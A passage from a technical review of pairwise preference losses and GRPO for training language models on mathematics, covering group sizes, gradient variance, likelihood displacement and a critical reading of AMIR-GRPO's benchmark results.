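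*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examined 24,998 groups of eight and found a correlation of 0.53 between checker errors in the same group. Errors were especially clustered for answers with fractions, square roots or symbolic expressions, although differences in difficulty between prompts may account for part of the correlation. If a checker rejects the form in which most correct answers to a prompt are written, a single answer in the expected form can be the only one accepted. Every pair in that group then compares it with a rejected answer, and equal prompt weights give this preference for a format as much influence as an even split between right and wrong solutions.

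## How many outputs and pairs are worth having

Once a model has generated eight outputs for a prompt, calculating the weights of all 28 pairs takes almost no computation, but generating a ninth output takes as much as generating each of the first eight. The number of pairs to use and the number of outputs to sample are therefore separate decisions.

### One random pair against all pairs

Drawing one pair at random gives a noisy estimate of the all-pairs gradient. In the group of four with rewards 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2, at the first step with $\beta=1$, the preferred output in the drawn pair gets a coefficient of 0.5 and the rejected one gets −0.5. Output b, with reward 0.6, wins two of the six possible pairs and loses one, so its coefficient is 0.5 a third of the time, −0.5 a sixth of the time and zero otherwise. The average is 0.083, which is the coefficient the all-pairs loss gives b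 every time.

Leng and colleagues make this argument in general. For a given group, the all-pairs gradient $g_{\text{all}}$ is the average of the random-pair gradient $g_{\text{pair}}$ over all the pairs that the trainer might have drawn. If $\mu$ is the expected value of both gradients, then

$$\mathbb E\|g_{\text{pair}}-\mu\|^2=\mathbb E\|g_{\text{all}}-\mu\|^2+\mathbb E\|g_{\text{pair}}-g_{\text{all}}\|^2$$

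The left side is the variance from training on one random pair. On the right, the first term is the variance from sampling the outputs, and the second is the variance from drawing one pair from them. The all-pairs loss averages over all pairs, which removes the second term, so its variance cannot be higher. This is an example of Rao-Blackwellization, which replaces a random choice with its average.

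The argument doesn't cover the pair of the best and worst outputs, because its gradient has a different expected value. It also doesn't predict how much the lower noise will improve accuracy. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the all-pairs gradients were smaller than the random-pair gradients and had fewer large spikes. This agrees with the theory, although Leng and colleagues note that gradient size does not directly measure variance.

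### Why 28 pairs are not 28 observations

Each of the eight outputs belongs to seven pairs. If one output contains an odd detour, that detour affects the gradient from all seven of its pairs, so averaging over them does not remove it.

Suppose the log-probability gradients of all outputs have independent noise of the same size, and all pairs have equal weight, as they do at the first step. Averaging 28 pairs made from 56 separate outputs would then divide the variance of a single pair by 28. The 28 pairs made from eight outputs share those outputs, so averaging them would divide the variance by only 9.3. For each group, the table gives the number of separate pairs whose average would be equally noisy.

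| Group | Pairs in the group | Equivalent separate pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 outputs, one correct | 7 | 1.75 |
| 8 outputs, four correct | 16 | 4 |
| 8 outputs, fully ranked | 28 | 9.3 |
| 64 outputs, 32 correct | 1,024 | 32 |
| 64 outputs, fully ranked | 2,016 | 93 |

The equivalent number of independent pairs grows roughly in proportion to the number of outputs, not the number of pairs. If only one output is correct, the equivalent number can't exceed two, no matter how many incorrect outputs the group contains, because every pair includes that one correct output.

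### GRPO's gradient as a U-statistic

The same reasoning applies to GRPO, because its mean-centred gradient is also an average over pairs, which statisticians call a U-statistic.

*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* uses a classical result to split this average into three parts. The first is the true gradient. The second is a sum with one term per output, and it equals the error that would remain if the trainer used the policy's true expected reward as the baseline. The third depends on pairs of outputs and comes from estimating the baseline from the group. The variance of the second part shrinks in proportion to $1/G$, and that of the third in proportion to $1/G^2$. Going from eight outputs to 16 raises the number of pairs from 28 to 120, but it only halves the variance of the second part, which is the main source of noise.

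In a test on 500 arithmetic questions with 0.5-billion-parameter models, groups of eight outputs gave almost the same error as the true baseline, and groups of 32 or 64 were nearly indistinguishable from it.

Training also averages over prompts. For $B$ prompts with $G$ outputs each, the error has the form

$$\frac{v_1}{B}+\frac{v_2}{BG}+\frac{v_3}{BG^2}$$

Here $v_1$ measures how much the true gradient differs from prompt to prompt, $v_2$ the noise from single outputs, and $v_3$ the noise from estimating the baseline. If the total number of outputs, $BG$, is fixed, larger groups leave room for fewer prompts. The first term then grows, the second stays the same and the third shrinks. The best compromise is

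$$G^*=\sqrt{v_3/v_1}$$

The group size $G^*$ depends on the model and the data, but not on the sampling budget, the number of updates or the learning-rate schedule. It minimizes an upper bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one, so it may not give the best policy in practice.

The optimum is also shallow. If $G^*$ is 16, groups of 8 or 32 raise the sum of the first and third terms by 25%, and the total by less. The experiments in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* are consistent with this. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the grade-school problems of GSM8K and 1,024 outputs per update. Groups of 32 did best at four of five checkpoints, but most differences between group sizes were not statistically significant, even with five training runs for each size.

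A 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH usually did best with groups of 64 outputs, but the test used only one run per setting. At 1,024 outputs per update, its accuracy was 76.8% with groups of 4, 74.9% with 8, 77.5% with 16, 76.3% with 32, 78.2% with 64 and 77.4% with 128, which is too irregular a pattern to identify the best group size.

### Accuracy with one pair and with all pairs

Leng and colleagues compared one pair with all pairs on stored outputs from 16 language models. A reward model scored the outputs, and the higher-scoring half of each group served as the preferred outputs. The 4- and 7-billion-parameter models trained with 16 outputs per prompt, and the 32-billion-parameter model trained with eight. The table shows average scores on up to 15 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction following.

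| Model | Before training | One random pair | Best against worst | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9 | 32.8 | 31.7 | 31.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 39.0 | 48.5 | 50.5 | 52.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 47.3 | 56.5 | 58.4 | 59.6 |

Training on all pairs gave a score 3.5 points higher than training on one random pair in the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.1 points higher in the largest one, but 1.0 point lower in the smallest. A drop from 57.5 to 48.5 on HumanEval+, a coding benchmark, accounts for about 70% of that gap. Raising $\beta$ from 2 to 10 made as large a difference in the smallest model, increasing the random-pair score from 31.8 to 32.8. The result contradicts the paper's claim of a consistent improvement, but it does not show that training on all pairs harms small models.

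Choosing the best and worst outputs instead of a random pair closes 57% of the gap in the 7-billion-parameter model and 61% in the 32-billion-parameter one. On the mathematics benchmarks alone, it closes 81% and 97%. One well-chosen pair can therefore do nearly as well as 64 pairs, or 16 for the largest model. Choosing this pair has the advantage of using the reward model's full ranking, while the all-pairs loss uses only which half each output belongs to.

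The all-pairs runs also trained on more text. Every run went through the prompts once in 1,139 steps, but single-pair training used two outputs per prompt and all-pairs training used eight or 16. The additional loss term that raises the probability of preferred outputs therefore had more examples. The results don't show how much of the benefit came from more pairs and how much came from more text.

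In the online experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model generated eight outputs for each mathematics problem. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 45.7 with single pairs and 46.6 with all pairs. Using all pairs gave higher scores on four benchmarks but lower scores on MATH-500 and Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions. Without the term for preferred outputs, the averages were 43.5 with single pairs and 45.9 with all pairs. Each run's scores come from the checkpoint that did best on these same benchmarks, so the 0.9-point lead in the main comparison is weak evidence that using all pairs is better.

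Comparing the mean score of the correct outputs with that of the incorrect ones requires only one comparison per group. This method scored 47.6 in the same online experiment, a point more than comparing all pairs, and 51.2 and 57.5 offline with the two larger models. The benefit of groups therefore seems to come mainly from using more outputs, and much less from comparing every pair separately.

Leng and colleagues also varied the group size in the 7-billion-parameter model. Scores generally rose from two outputs to eight, with small further gains or losses at 16. The simple noise model predicts this pattern. In balanced groups, going from two outputs to eight removes 75% of the variance, and going from eight to 16 removes only another 12.5% of the original amount.

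### Training with two outputs per prompt

Wu and colleagues, who described GRPO as "secretly DPO", tested a method called 2-GRPO that samples two outputs per prompt, the smallest group that allows a comparison. GRPO's usual formula then gives the outputs advantages of 1 and −1 if the first is correct and the second incorrect, and zero if both have the same reward.

Two outputs give a very poor estimate of the success rate, but the advantages are correct on average. Suppose the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$. A correct output gets an advantage of 1 only if its partner is incorrect, which happens with probability $1-p$, so its expected advantage is $1-p$. An incorrect output gets −1 only if its partner is correct, so its expected advantage is $-p$. Both equal the reward minus the success rate, which is the advantage a mean-centred method would compute with an unlimited group.

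GRPO with a very large group also divides this advantage by the standard deviation, so shrinking the group changes the relative weights of prompts as well as the noise. In 2-GRPO, a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time gets 19% as much weight as one it solves half the time, compared with 32% in GRPO with groups of 16.

Wu and colleagues compared GRPO using groups of two outputs (2-GRPO) with ordinary GRPO using groups of 16, on three models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Each update used 512 outputs, from 256 prompts in 2-GRPO and 32 in ordinary GRPO. Both methods went through the training problems ten times, so 2-GRPO generated about 150,000 outputs in total, 12.5% of ordinary GRPO's 1.2 million. 2-GRPO's average score across five mathematics benchmarks was 98.1% of ordinary GRPO's, and its training took 21% of the time.

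The 98.1% figure includes accuracy the models had before training, so it overstates how much of GRPO's benefit 2-GRPO kept. 2-GRPO kept about 94% of GRPO's gain in average accuracy overall, and 85% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The two smaller models did worse with 2-GRPO in all 15 comparisons of average accuracy, while the 7-billion-parameter model did better in six of ten.

Some drops in performance were large. On AIME 2025, the distilled model solved 46.8% of problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 56.4% after ordinary GRPO, a difference of 9.56 points, or about three of the 30 problems. But on the same measure, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 4.63 points when trained on MATH.

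Another variant replaces pairs with equal rewards until the batch is full, as *DAPO* does with larger groups. In a longer run on MATH, the variant reached higher test accuracy than groups of 16 in less time. Wu and colleagues call the extra sampling negligible compared with the savings from small groups.

### What each comparison holds fixed

Using every output in a group is consistent with preferring small groups when sampling, because the two sets of experiments tested different choices. In their online experiment, Leng and colleagues already had eight outputs for each prompt, and single-pair training ignored six of them. Wu and colleagues kept the number of outputs per update the same and spread them over more prompts.

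However, the 2-GRPO experiment does not show that two outputs per prompt are the best use of a fixed budget. It compares a short 2-GRPO run with an ordinary GRPO run that generated eight times as many outputs. Accuracy often rises quickly at first and slowly later, so ordinary GRPO might also have reached most of its final score after an eighth of its training. Comparing both methods at the same total number of outputs would test this.

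Wu and colleagues also set the learning rate eight times as high for 2-GRPO, following a rule that scales it with batch size. But they measure batch size in outputs, and both batches had 512 outputs.

### Pairs without a contrast

The probability that a group contains both correct and incorrect outputs is $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$. For small groups it drops sharply as prompts get harder.

| Success rate | $G=2$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=32$ |
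|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99% | >99% | >99% |
| 20% | 32% | 83% | 97% | >99% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 34% | 56% | 81% |
| 1% | 2% | 8% | 15% | 28% |

At a 5% success rate, a single pair of outputs to a prompt has no contrast 90.5% of the time. However, eight pairs contain as many outputs as one group of 16, and Wu and colleagues prove that they are at least as likely to include a success, provided that training never lowers the success rate below its starting value. If the rate stays at 5%, the probability is 56% either way. Few of the successes in pairs go unused, because this happens only when both outputs in a pair succeed.

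This argument assumes that both methods sample the same total number of outputs, but in the main experiment they did not. Over ten passes, 2-GRPO sampled 20 outputs per prompt and ordinary GRPO sampled 160. If the success rate stayed at 1%, the probability of at least one success during training would be 18% for 2-GRPO and 80% for ordinary GRPO.

Large groups give a less noisy contrast for each prompt. Under the simple noise model, comparing one correct output with 15 incorrect ones gives 53% of the variance of comparing it with just one. Pairs can make up for this by covering more prompts, which reduces the noise from differences between prompts.

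Bay and Yearick find that a prompt with a 50% success rate needs 11 outputs for the expected size of its GRPO gradient to reach 95% of its large-group value, while a prompt with a 5% success rate needs 69. With groups of eight, the two prompts reach 93% and 54% of their large-group values. These figures count groups whose outputs all succeed or all fail as zero, and they don't account for the compute used for sampling. For the harder prompt, a group of 69 gives about 1.8 times the expected gradient of a group of eight, but requires 8.6 times as many outputs.

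### More prompts or larger groups

The best division of outputs also depends on how the trainer chooses prompts. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 38,000 mathematics problems. Given eight attempts at each problem, the untrained model never solved 34.3% of them and always solved 17.1%. When training drew problems at random, the share of groups whose outputs were all correct or all wrong was 62% with four outputs per group, 48% with eight, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32. Each doubling removed about a fifth of these groups, because most came from problems that the model almost always or almost never solved.

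Koyluoglu then compared random selection with a method that predicts which prompts will produce outputs with contrasting rewards. The method sorts prompts into difficulty levels by the untrained model's success rate, then samples mostly from the levels whose groups have recently shown the widest spread of rewards. The table gives accuracy on 500 unseen problems after 250 updates of 128 outputs each. Each entry is the average of two runs at the best learning rate for that setting.

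| Prompts × outputs per prompt | Random prompts | Prompts selected in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 4 | 40.87% | 42.94% |
| 16 × 8 | 41.43% | 42.30% |
| 8 × 16 | 41.45% | 42.25% |
| 4 × 32 | 41.59% | 42.53% |

With random prompts, large groups did slightly better, probably because they more often contained a contrast. With selected prompts, the best setting had the most prompts and the smallest groups. The differences within each column are at most 0.72 points, so they are only suggestive. The learning rate mattered much more. Doubling it from its best value lowered accuracy from 40.95% to 36.89% with four random prompts and four outputs each.

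Having more groups with a contrast was not enough to improve the model. Across ten combinations of prompts and group sizes, the share of uniform groups that selection removed had almost no correlation with the gain in accuracy. The gain was larger when each update mixed prompts of different difficulty, but when Koyluoglu deliberately increased this variety, accuracy rose much less than expected from the correlation.

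Resampling, the other way to ensure a contrast, requires generating many more outputs. With eight random prompts and eight outputs each, DAPO discarded half of its groups and generated 137 outputs per update instead of 64. Its accuracy was 42.51%, close to the 42.25% reached with advance selection. Pairs lack a contrast more often than groups of eight, so resampling discards a larger share of them.

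Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, found that the best group size rose with the total budget of outputs and then levelled off. In experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours, they divided a fixed number of outputs among prompts, outputs per prompt and updates. For problems that a 7-billion-parameter model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, the best group size reached 512. For problems with a success rate of at most 6.25%, it levelled off at a smaller size. They explain that large groups spend many outputs on problems that the model still fails to solve, while smaller groups allow more updates on those it does solve.

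This conflicts with the U-statistic result, in which the best group size doesn't depend on the budget. The theory assumes fresh prompts, whereas real training reuses the same ones many times. Cheng and colleagues found that with 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best group size levelled off at 256, and groups of 512 led to overfitting. They also suggest that updates for one problem can undo progress on others, and that larger groups spread progress more evenly.

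The best group size also depends on what the trainer measures. In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with groups of two to 32 outputs. The table shows its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Outputs per prompt | Accuracy | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9% | 70.5% |
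| 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |

Accuracy rose steadily with group size, but the share of problems solved in 256 attempts was lowest with groups of eight. Plyusov and colleagues suggest that medium-sized groups often contain both correct and incorrect outputs but miss rare correct methods, so training reinforces common methods at the expense of rare ones. Suppose the model solves a prompt half the time, and 5% of all outputs use a rare correct method. The chance that a group contains both correct and incorrect outputs but no example of the rare method is then 45% with two outputs, 66% with eight and 19% with 32. Groups of two are more often all correct or all incorrect, so they change the policy less often, and large groups usually include the rare method.

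## The pairwise loss as one term of a training objective

A larger group gives the pairwise loss more comparisons, but each comparison depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so the loss can fall even while both outputs become less likely. Trainers often use DPO alone, but some add a term that directly raises the probability of good outputs, and others add the pairwise loss to GRPO.

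### How a preferred output becomes less likely

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred outputs. The lost probability has to go to other outputs, which is harmless if they are equally good. That may often be the case in general instruction following, where DPO and similar methods have worked well, but the other outputs can also be much worse.

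Their simplest experiments used DPO on a single prompt, which contained a statement and asked the model to agree or disagree in one token. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03 and made other spellings of the same word more likely. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and made "Yes" more likely.

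DPO can lower the preferred token's score because of how a language model computes scores. The model represents the text so far as one vector and each possible next token as another, and a token's score is the inner product of the two. DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and the vectors are (−2, 1) for "No", (−3, 1) for "Never" and (3, 1) for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 0), and adding it to the text's vector changes the score of "No" by −2, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by 3. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but both scores fall and the score of "Yes" rises.

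For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors for the two texts. They sorted the pairs in a preference dataset by this score and trained on 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking. The more similar the pairs were, the more the probability of the preferred outputs fell, and with the least similar pairs it rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the decline. According to *DPO-Shift* (2025), the decline also appears on test data.

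Displacement can cause training to have the opposite of its intended effect. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, labelled refusals as better, and used a reward model to break ties. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%. Adding a likelihood term on the preferred answers prevented the drop. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity raised the refusal rates further.

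Ranked groups can contain pairs of correct outputs that differ only in stated confidence, unless the reward margin or the pairing rule excludes those pairs.

Length normalisation adds another way for good outputs to lose probability. If two outputs start with the same tokens, a loss on summed log-ratios pushes the probabilities of those tokens up and down equally, so the pushes cancel. If the loss averages the log-ratios per token instead, they cancel only when the outputs have the same length. If the preferred output has 1,000 tokens and the rejected one 500, the downward push on every shared token is twice as strong as the upward push.

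### A likelihood term on the preferred outputs

Leng and colleagues counter the decline by adding the average log-probability per token of the preferred outputs. For a group with a set $P$ of preferred outputs, the total loss is

$$L_{\text{total}}=L-\frac{\alpha}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where $L$ is the all-pairs loss or another group loss, and $\alpha$ is 1. The added term is ordinary supervised training on the good outputs, without a reference policy or rejected outputs.

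The all-pairs loss pushes the preferred outputs up and the rejected ones down with equal total strength. With $\beta=5$, that strength is 2.5 on each side at the first step, and the likelihood term adds 1 to the upward side. Once every preferred output leads by 0.5 per token, the pairwise strength has dropped to 0.38 on each side, and the likelihood term, still at 1, supplies most of the training signal.

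The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's scores after Leng and colleagues trained it on stored outputs with $\beta=2$. Each score is an average over 15 benchmarks, and the model scored 39.0 before training.

| Loss | Without the term, best checkpoint | Without the term, last step | With the term, last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random pair | 45.8 | 45.6 | 48.3 |
| All pairs | 45.7 | 11.3 | 52.0 |
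| Comparison of averages | 42.2 | 2.1 | 47.8 |
| Preferred set against whole group (MPO) | 42.7 | 4.5 | 51.2 |
| Each preferred output against all rejected ones (softmax) | 46.1 | 8.8 | 50.0 |

Without the likelihood term, all four group losses produced their best checkpoints within the first 300 of 1,139 steps, and the models later collapsed. The average mathematics score of the model trained on all pairs fell from 32.0 before training to 3.1 at the end. A smaller 4-billion-parameter model fell from 27.9 to 17.5 on its own set of benchmarks.

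The 7-billion-parameter model did not collapse when trained on one random pair, possibly because the group losses separate preferred from rejected outputs more strongly, as Leng and colleagues found in runs that included the likelihood term. If so, the likelihood term becomes more important as the loss compares more outputs.

The likelihood term alone also works less well than the two terms combined. Training the same model only on preferred outputs raised its score by 3.7 points, the all-pairs loss alone raised it by 6.7 at its best checkpoint, and the two together raised it by 13.0.

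When the policy generated the outputs during training, the differences were much smaller. These are average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Loss | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|
| One random pair | 43.5 | 45.7 |
| All pairs | 45.9 | 46.6 |
| Comparison of averages | 46.6 | 47.6 |
| MPO | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Softmax | 44.1 | 47.3 |

Supervised training on correct outputs alone reached 43.1. Adding the likelihood term to the softmax loss improved scores on all six benchmarks. Adding it to the all-pairs loss raised three scores and lowered three, with Minerva falling from 42.3 to 38.2. The average rose mainly because of AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, which have only 30 and 40 problems. These scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show any later decline.

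Fresh sampling partly protects against displacement. If training shifts probability to bad outputs, those outputs appear in later groups, where the checker marks them incorrect and the loss lowers their probability, whereas a fixed dataset never contains them. This would explain why the likelihood term matters less online, though Leng and colleagues did not test this directly.

### GRPO can also displace good outputs

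The pairwise loss still needs the likelihood term when it is added to GRPO, because GRPO's advantages also sum to zero within a group. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how a single GRPO update changes the log-probability of correct outputs. For each question, they sampled eight outputs and, if the group contained both correct and incorrect ones, made the update from the original parameters.

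Deng and colleagues found that correct outputs became less likely for a sizeable share of the questions in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In two Qwen models, the likelihood of correct outputs rose only slightly for many questions. It rose much more when the researchers set all negative advantages to zero. In the worst-affected groups, the incorrect outputs were often almost correct or had the right answer in the wrong format, so lowering their probability also lowered the probability of reasoning they shared with the correct outputs.

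*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that call tools. It finds that the effect is worse when the incorrect outputs resemble the correct ones, or when the model already assigns the incorrect outputs a low probability.

Dropping the negative examples altogether lowered the average performance of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 1.3% in experiments by Deng and colleagues. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) also found that training only on positive examples was unstable and could collapse. Deng and colleagues instead reduce the penalty on the tokens in incorrect outputs that most harm the correct outputs. This improved results on mathematics benchmarks for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

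### The AMIR-GRPO objective

AMIR-GRPO leaves GRPO unchanged and adds the pairwise term. Training maximises

$$J=J_{\text{GRPO}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\log\sigma\big(\beta(\bar h_i-\bar h_j)\big)$$

Here $S$ contains every pair in the batch whose reward difference exceeds the margin, $\bar h_i$ is the length-normalised log-ratio, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the pairwise term. $J_{\text{GRPO}}$ includes clipping and the KL penalty, and there is no likelihood term.

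Yari and Koto adjust $\lambda$ during training because a fixed value could make the pairwise term either negligible or dominant. The procedure for each batch is:

1. Compute the GRPO loss and the pairwise loss.
2. Calculate the pairwise term's share of the total.
3. If the share is below a target range, multiply $\lambda$ by a factor above 1. If it is above the range, multiply $\lambda$ by a factor below 1.

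The paper doesn't specify the range, the factors, or how to measure the share when the GRPO loss is close to zero. At the first update after sampling, every probability ratio is 1, so the reward part of the GRPO objective equals the average advantage, which is zero whatever the rewards. Only the KL penalty can make the objective nonzero, although the gradient from the rewards may be large. Under a rule based on raw loss values, the pairwise term would then appear to be nearly the whole objective, and the rule would keep reducing $\lambda$. To avoid this, the rule needs another measure of size or a lower limit on $\lambda$.

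*VH-GPO* (2026), a method for training agents, applies the ordinary GRPO loss to groups whose attempts receive different rewards. Groups in which every attempt failed can contribute three auxiliary losses, one of them pairwise, but only if the method finds and verifies a recovery from the failure. The method normalises the GRPO and auxiliary losses separately and gives them fixed weights. The pairwise loss therefore adds a training signal where GRPO has none, whereas AMIR-GRPO mostly applies both losses to the same groups.

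### What limits the pairwise step

The pairwise term in AMIR-GRPO has no clipping, so it can keep raising a token's probability after clipping has stopped the GRPO term from doing so. This matters only if the trainer makes several updates from one batch. With one update per batch, the default in Hugging Face's training library, GRPO's clipping has no effect.

*Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* tested a version of GRPO that keeps the group-relative advantages but drops the constraints inherited from PPO, including clipping. This version trained stably and beat GRPO on 17 of 27 tasks.

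Other parts of AMIR-GRPO limit the pairwise step. A pair's weight is at most $\beta$ before it is multiplied by $\lambda$, and it shrinks as the preferred output moves further ahead of the other. The KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference. Yari and Koto also use a small learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ and train only small adapter matrices.

The pairwise term does not depend on the old policy, so it needs no correction for outputs from an earlier version of the model. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes this as a general difference between DPO, which can learn from outputs generated in advance, and GRPO, which needs outputs from the current policy. In AMIR-GRPO, however, the GRPO term limits how long a batch remains useful.

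Adjusting $\lambda$ can undo one of these limits. Suppose the GRPO loss keeps a steady size and every pair goes from no lead to $\beta(\bar h_i-\bar h_j)=2$. The pairwise loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, so $\lambda$ must become about 5.5 times as large to maintain that loss's share of the objective. Meanwhile, the logistic factor drops from 0.5 to 0.12. Together, these changes make the push on each pair about 1.3 times as strong as at the start, although the pairs are already well separated. A wide target range or an upper limit on $\lambda$ would reduce the problem. Without either, adjusting $\lambda$ largely cancels the weakening that keeps DPO from driving outputs apart indefinitely.

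### Results on mathematics problems

Yari and Koto trained two Qwen2.5-Instruct models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. They used groups of eight outputs and a reward for correctness, format and calibration. They tested the models on GSM8K's test problems and six other datasets, with eight outputs per problem.

The results use Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ outputs is correct. For a problem with $c$ correct outputs out of $n$, the estimate is

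$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

One correct output in eight gives a Pass@1 of 12.5% and a Pass@4 of 50%. The table shows the percentages for GRPO, then for AMIR-GRPO.

| Benchmark | Measure | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Gemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Pass@1 | 83.6 → 83.4 | 90.4 → 90.2 | 86.2 → 86.4 |
| GSM8K | Pass@4 | 93.6 → 93.4 | 96.4 → 96.2 | 92.8 → 93.2 |
| AIME 2025 | Pass@1 | 0.8 → 2.1 | 4.2 → 5.8 | 3.7 → 5.8 |
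| AIME 2025 | Pass@4 | 3.3 → 8.3 | 12.1 → 13.8 | 5.9 → 12.4 |
| AMC 2023 | Pass@1 | 30.9 → 32.8 | 45.0 → 47.8 | 29.4 → 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 | Pass@4 | 52.3 → 53.5 | 63.7 → 73.1 | 39.2 → 48.2 |
| OlympiadBench | Pass@1 | 26.4 → 27.0 | 36.2 → 36.4 | 22.2 → 22.7 |
| OlympiadBench | Pass@4 | 40.9 → 42.4 | 50.5 → 50.6 | 31.6 → 33.0 |
| LiveMathBench | Pass@1 | 19.0 → 23.1 | 27.4 → 30.2 | 13.9 → 15.8 |
| LiveMathBench | Pass@4 | 27.3 → 39.2 | 41.7 → 45.1 | 20.9 → 22.1 |

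AMIR-GRPO showed no clear gain on GSM8K, the only benchmark that resembles the training problems. It scored higher with every model on the other six, including Minerva and the multiple-choice set AQUA-RAT. The average gains in Pass@1 were 1.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 1.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 2.0 for Gemma. In Pass@4 they were 3.6, 2.8 and 3.4 points, respectively.

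The largest gains often come from very small benchmarks. On AIME 2025, the 3-billion-parameter model's scores correspond to two correct outputs out of 240 with GRPO and five with AMIR-GRPO, each on a different problem. Those three additional outputs account for the whole five-point gain in Pass@4. On the 40 problems of AMC 2023, the 7-billion-parameter model gains 2.8 points in Pass@1. This is less than the standard error of the difference between two scores near 45%, which is 3.9 points by the rough formula from *The Markovian Thinker*.

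On the larger benchmarks, OlympiadBench, Minerva and AQUA-RAT, the Pass@1 gains are small, ranging from 0.2 to 1.4 points, but all nine are positive. This consistency is some evidence of a real improvement, though weaker than nine independent experiments would provide. All benchmark scores for a model come from the same pair of training runs, so one lucky run could raise all of them.

The GSM8K result may partly reflect how often the models already solved these problems. If a model solves every problem 90% of the time, all eight outputs are correct in 43% of groups, and the share is higher if difficulty varies around the same average. In those groups, only differences in format and calibration can create pairs. AMIR-GRPO improved calibration in every setting, as measured by the squared difference between stated confidence and correctness, so some of the additional training signal taught the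 models to judge their answers rather than to find better ones.

Yari and Koto also added the pairwise term to GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips the probability ratio of a whole output instead of each token's. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Pass@1 rose from 3.7% to 7.1% on AIME 2025, from 45.6% to 47.5% on AMC 2023, from 29.1% to 33.2% on LiveMathBench and from 90.3% to 90.5% on GSM8K. Changing the base method could matter just as much as adding the pairwise term, since GSPO alone had a Pass@4 of 47.2% on LiveMathBench, higher than AMIR-GRPO's 45.1%.

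### Wider margins and three more problems

On LiveMathBench, Yari and Koto compared the average log-probability per token of Gemma's correct and incorrect outputs. The gap was 2.7 times as wide after AMIR-GRPO as after GRPO. The pairwise term trains almost exactly this gap, so the result confirms that the term has its intended effect, but not that the model reasons better. It also does not show whether correct outputs became more likely, because the gap can widen while both probabilities fall.

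The coverage analysis asks which AMC 2023 problems the 3-billion-parameter model can solve at least once in 16 attempts. The published percentages match a total of 34 solvable problems:

| Solved by | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, GRPO and AMIR-GRPO | 24 | 70.6% |
| Untrained model and AMIR-GRPO | 4 | 11.8% |
| AMIR-GRPO only | 3 | 8.8% |
| Untrained model and GRPO | 1 | 2.9% |
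| GRPO and AMIR-GRPO | 1 | 2.9% |
| Untrained model only | 1 | 2.9% |
| GRPO only | 0 | 0% |

In total, the untrained model solved 30 problems, GRPO 26 and AMIR-GRPO 32. AMIR-GRPO's advantage over GRPO therefore comes mostly from problems that the untrained model could already solve. Yari and Koto interpret the three problems solved only by AMIR-GRPO as an expansion of what the model can do, but luck could also explain them. If all three models had a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, there would be an 11% chance that only AMIR-GRPO solved it within 16 attempts.

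Two further analyses have similar limits. On six AMC problems, Gemma's outputs varied more in average log-probability per token after AMIR-GRPO than after GRPO. Yari and Koto take this as a sign of more diverse reasoning, but outputs can differ in probability without using different methods. They also located the first mistake in each incorrect solution from the 7-billion-parameter model. After AMIR-GRPO, a smaller share of first mistakes came at the start or end of the solution. A larger share therefore came in the middle, so this shift does not mean the model made fewer mistakes overall.

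### Testing whether the ordering matters

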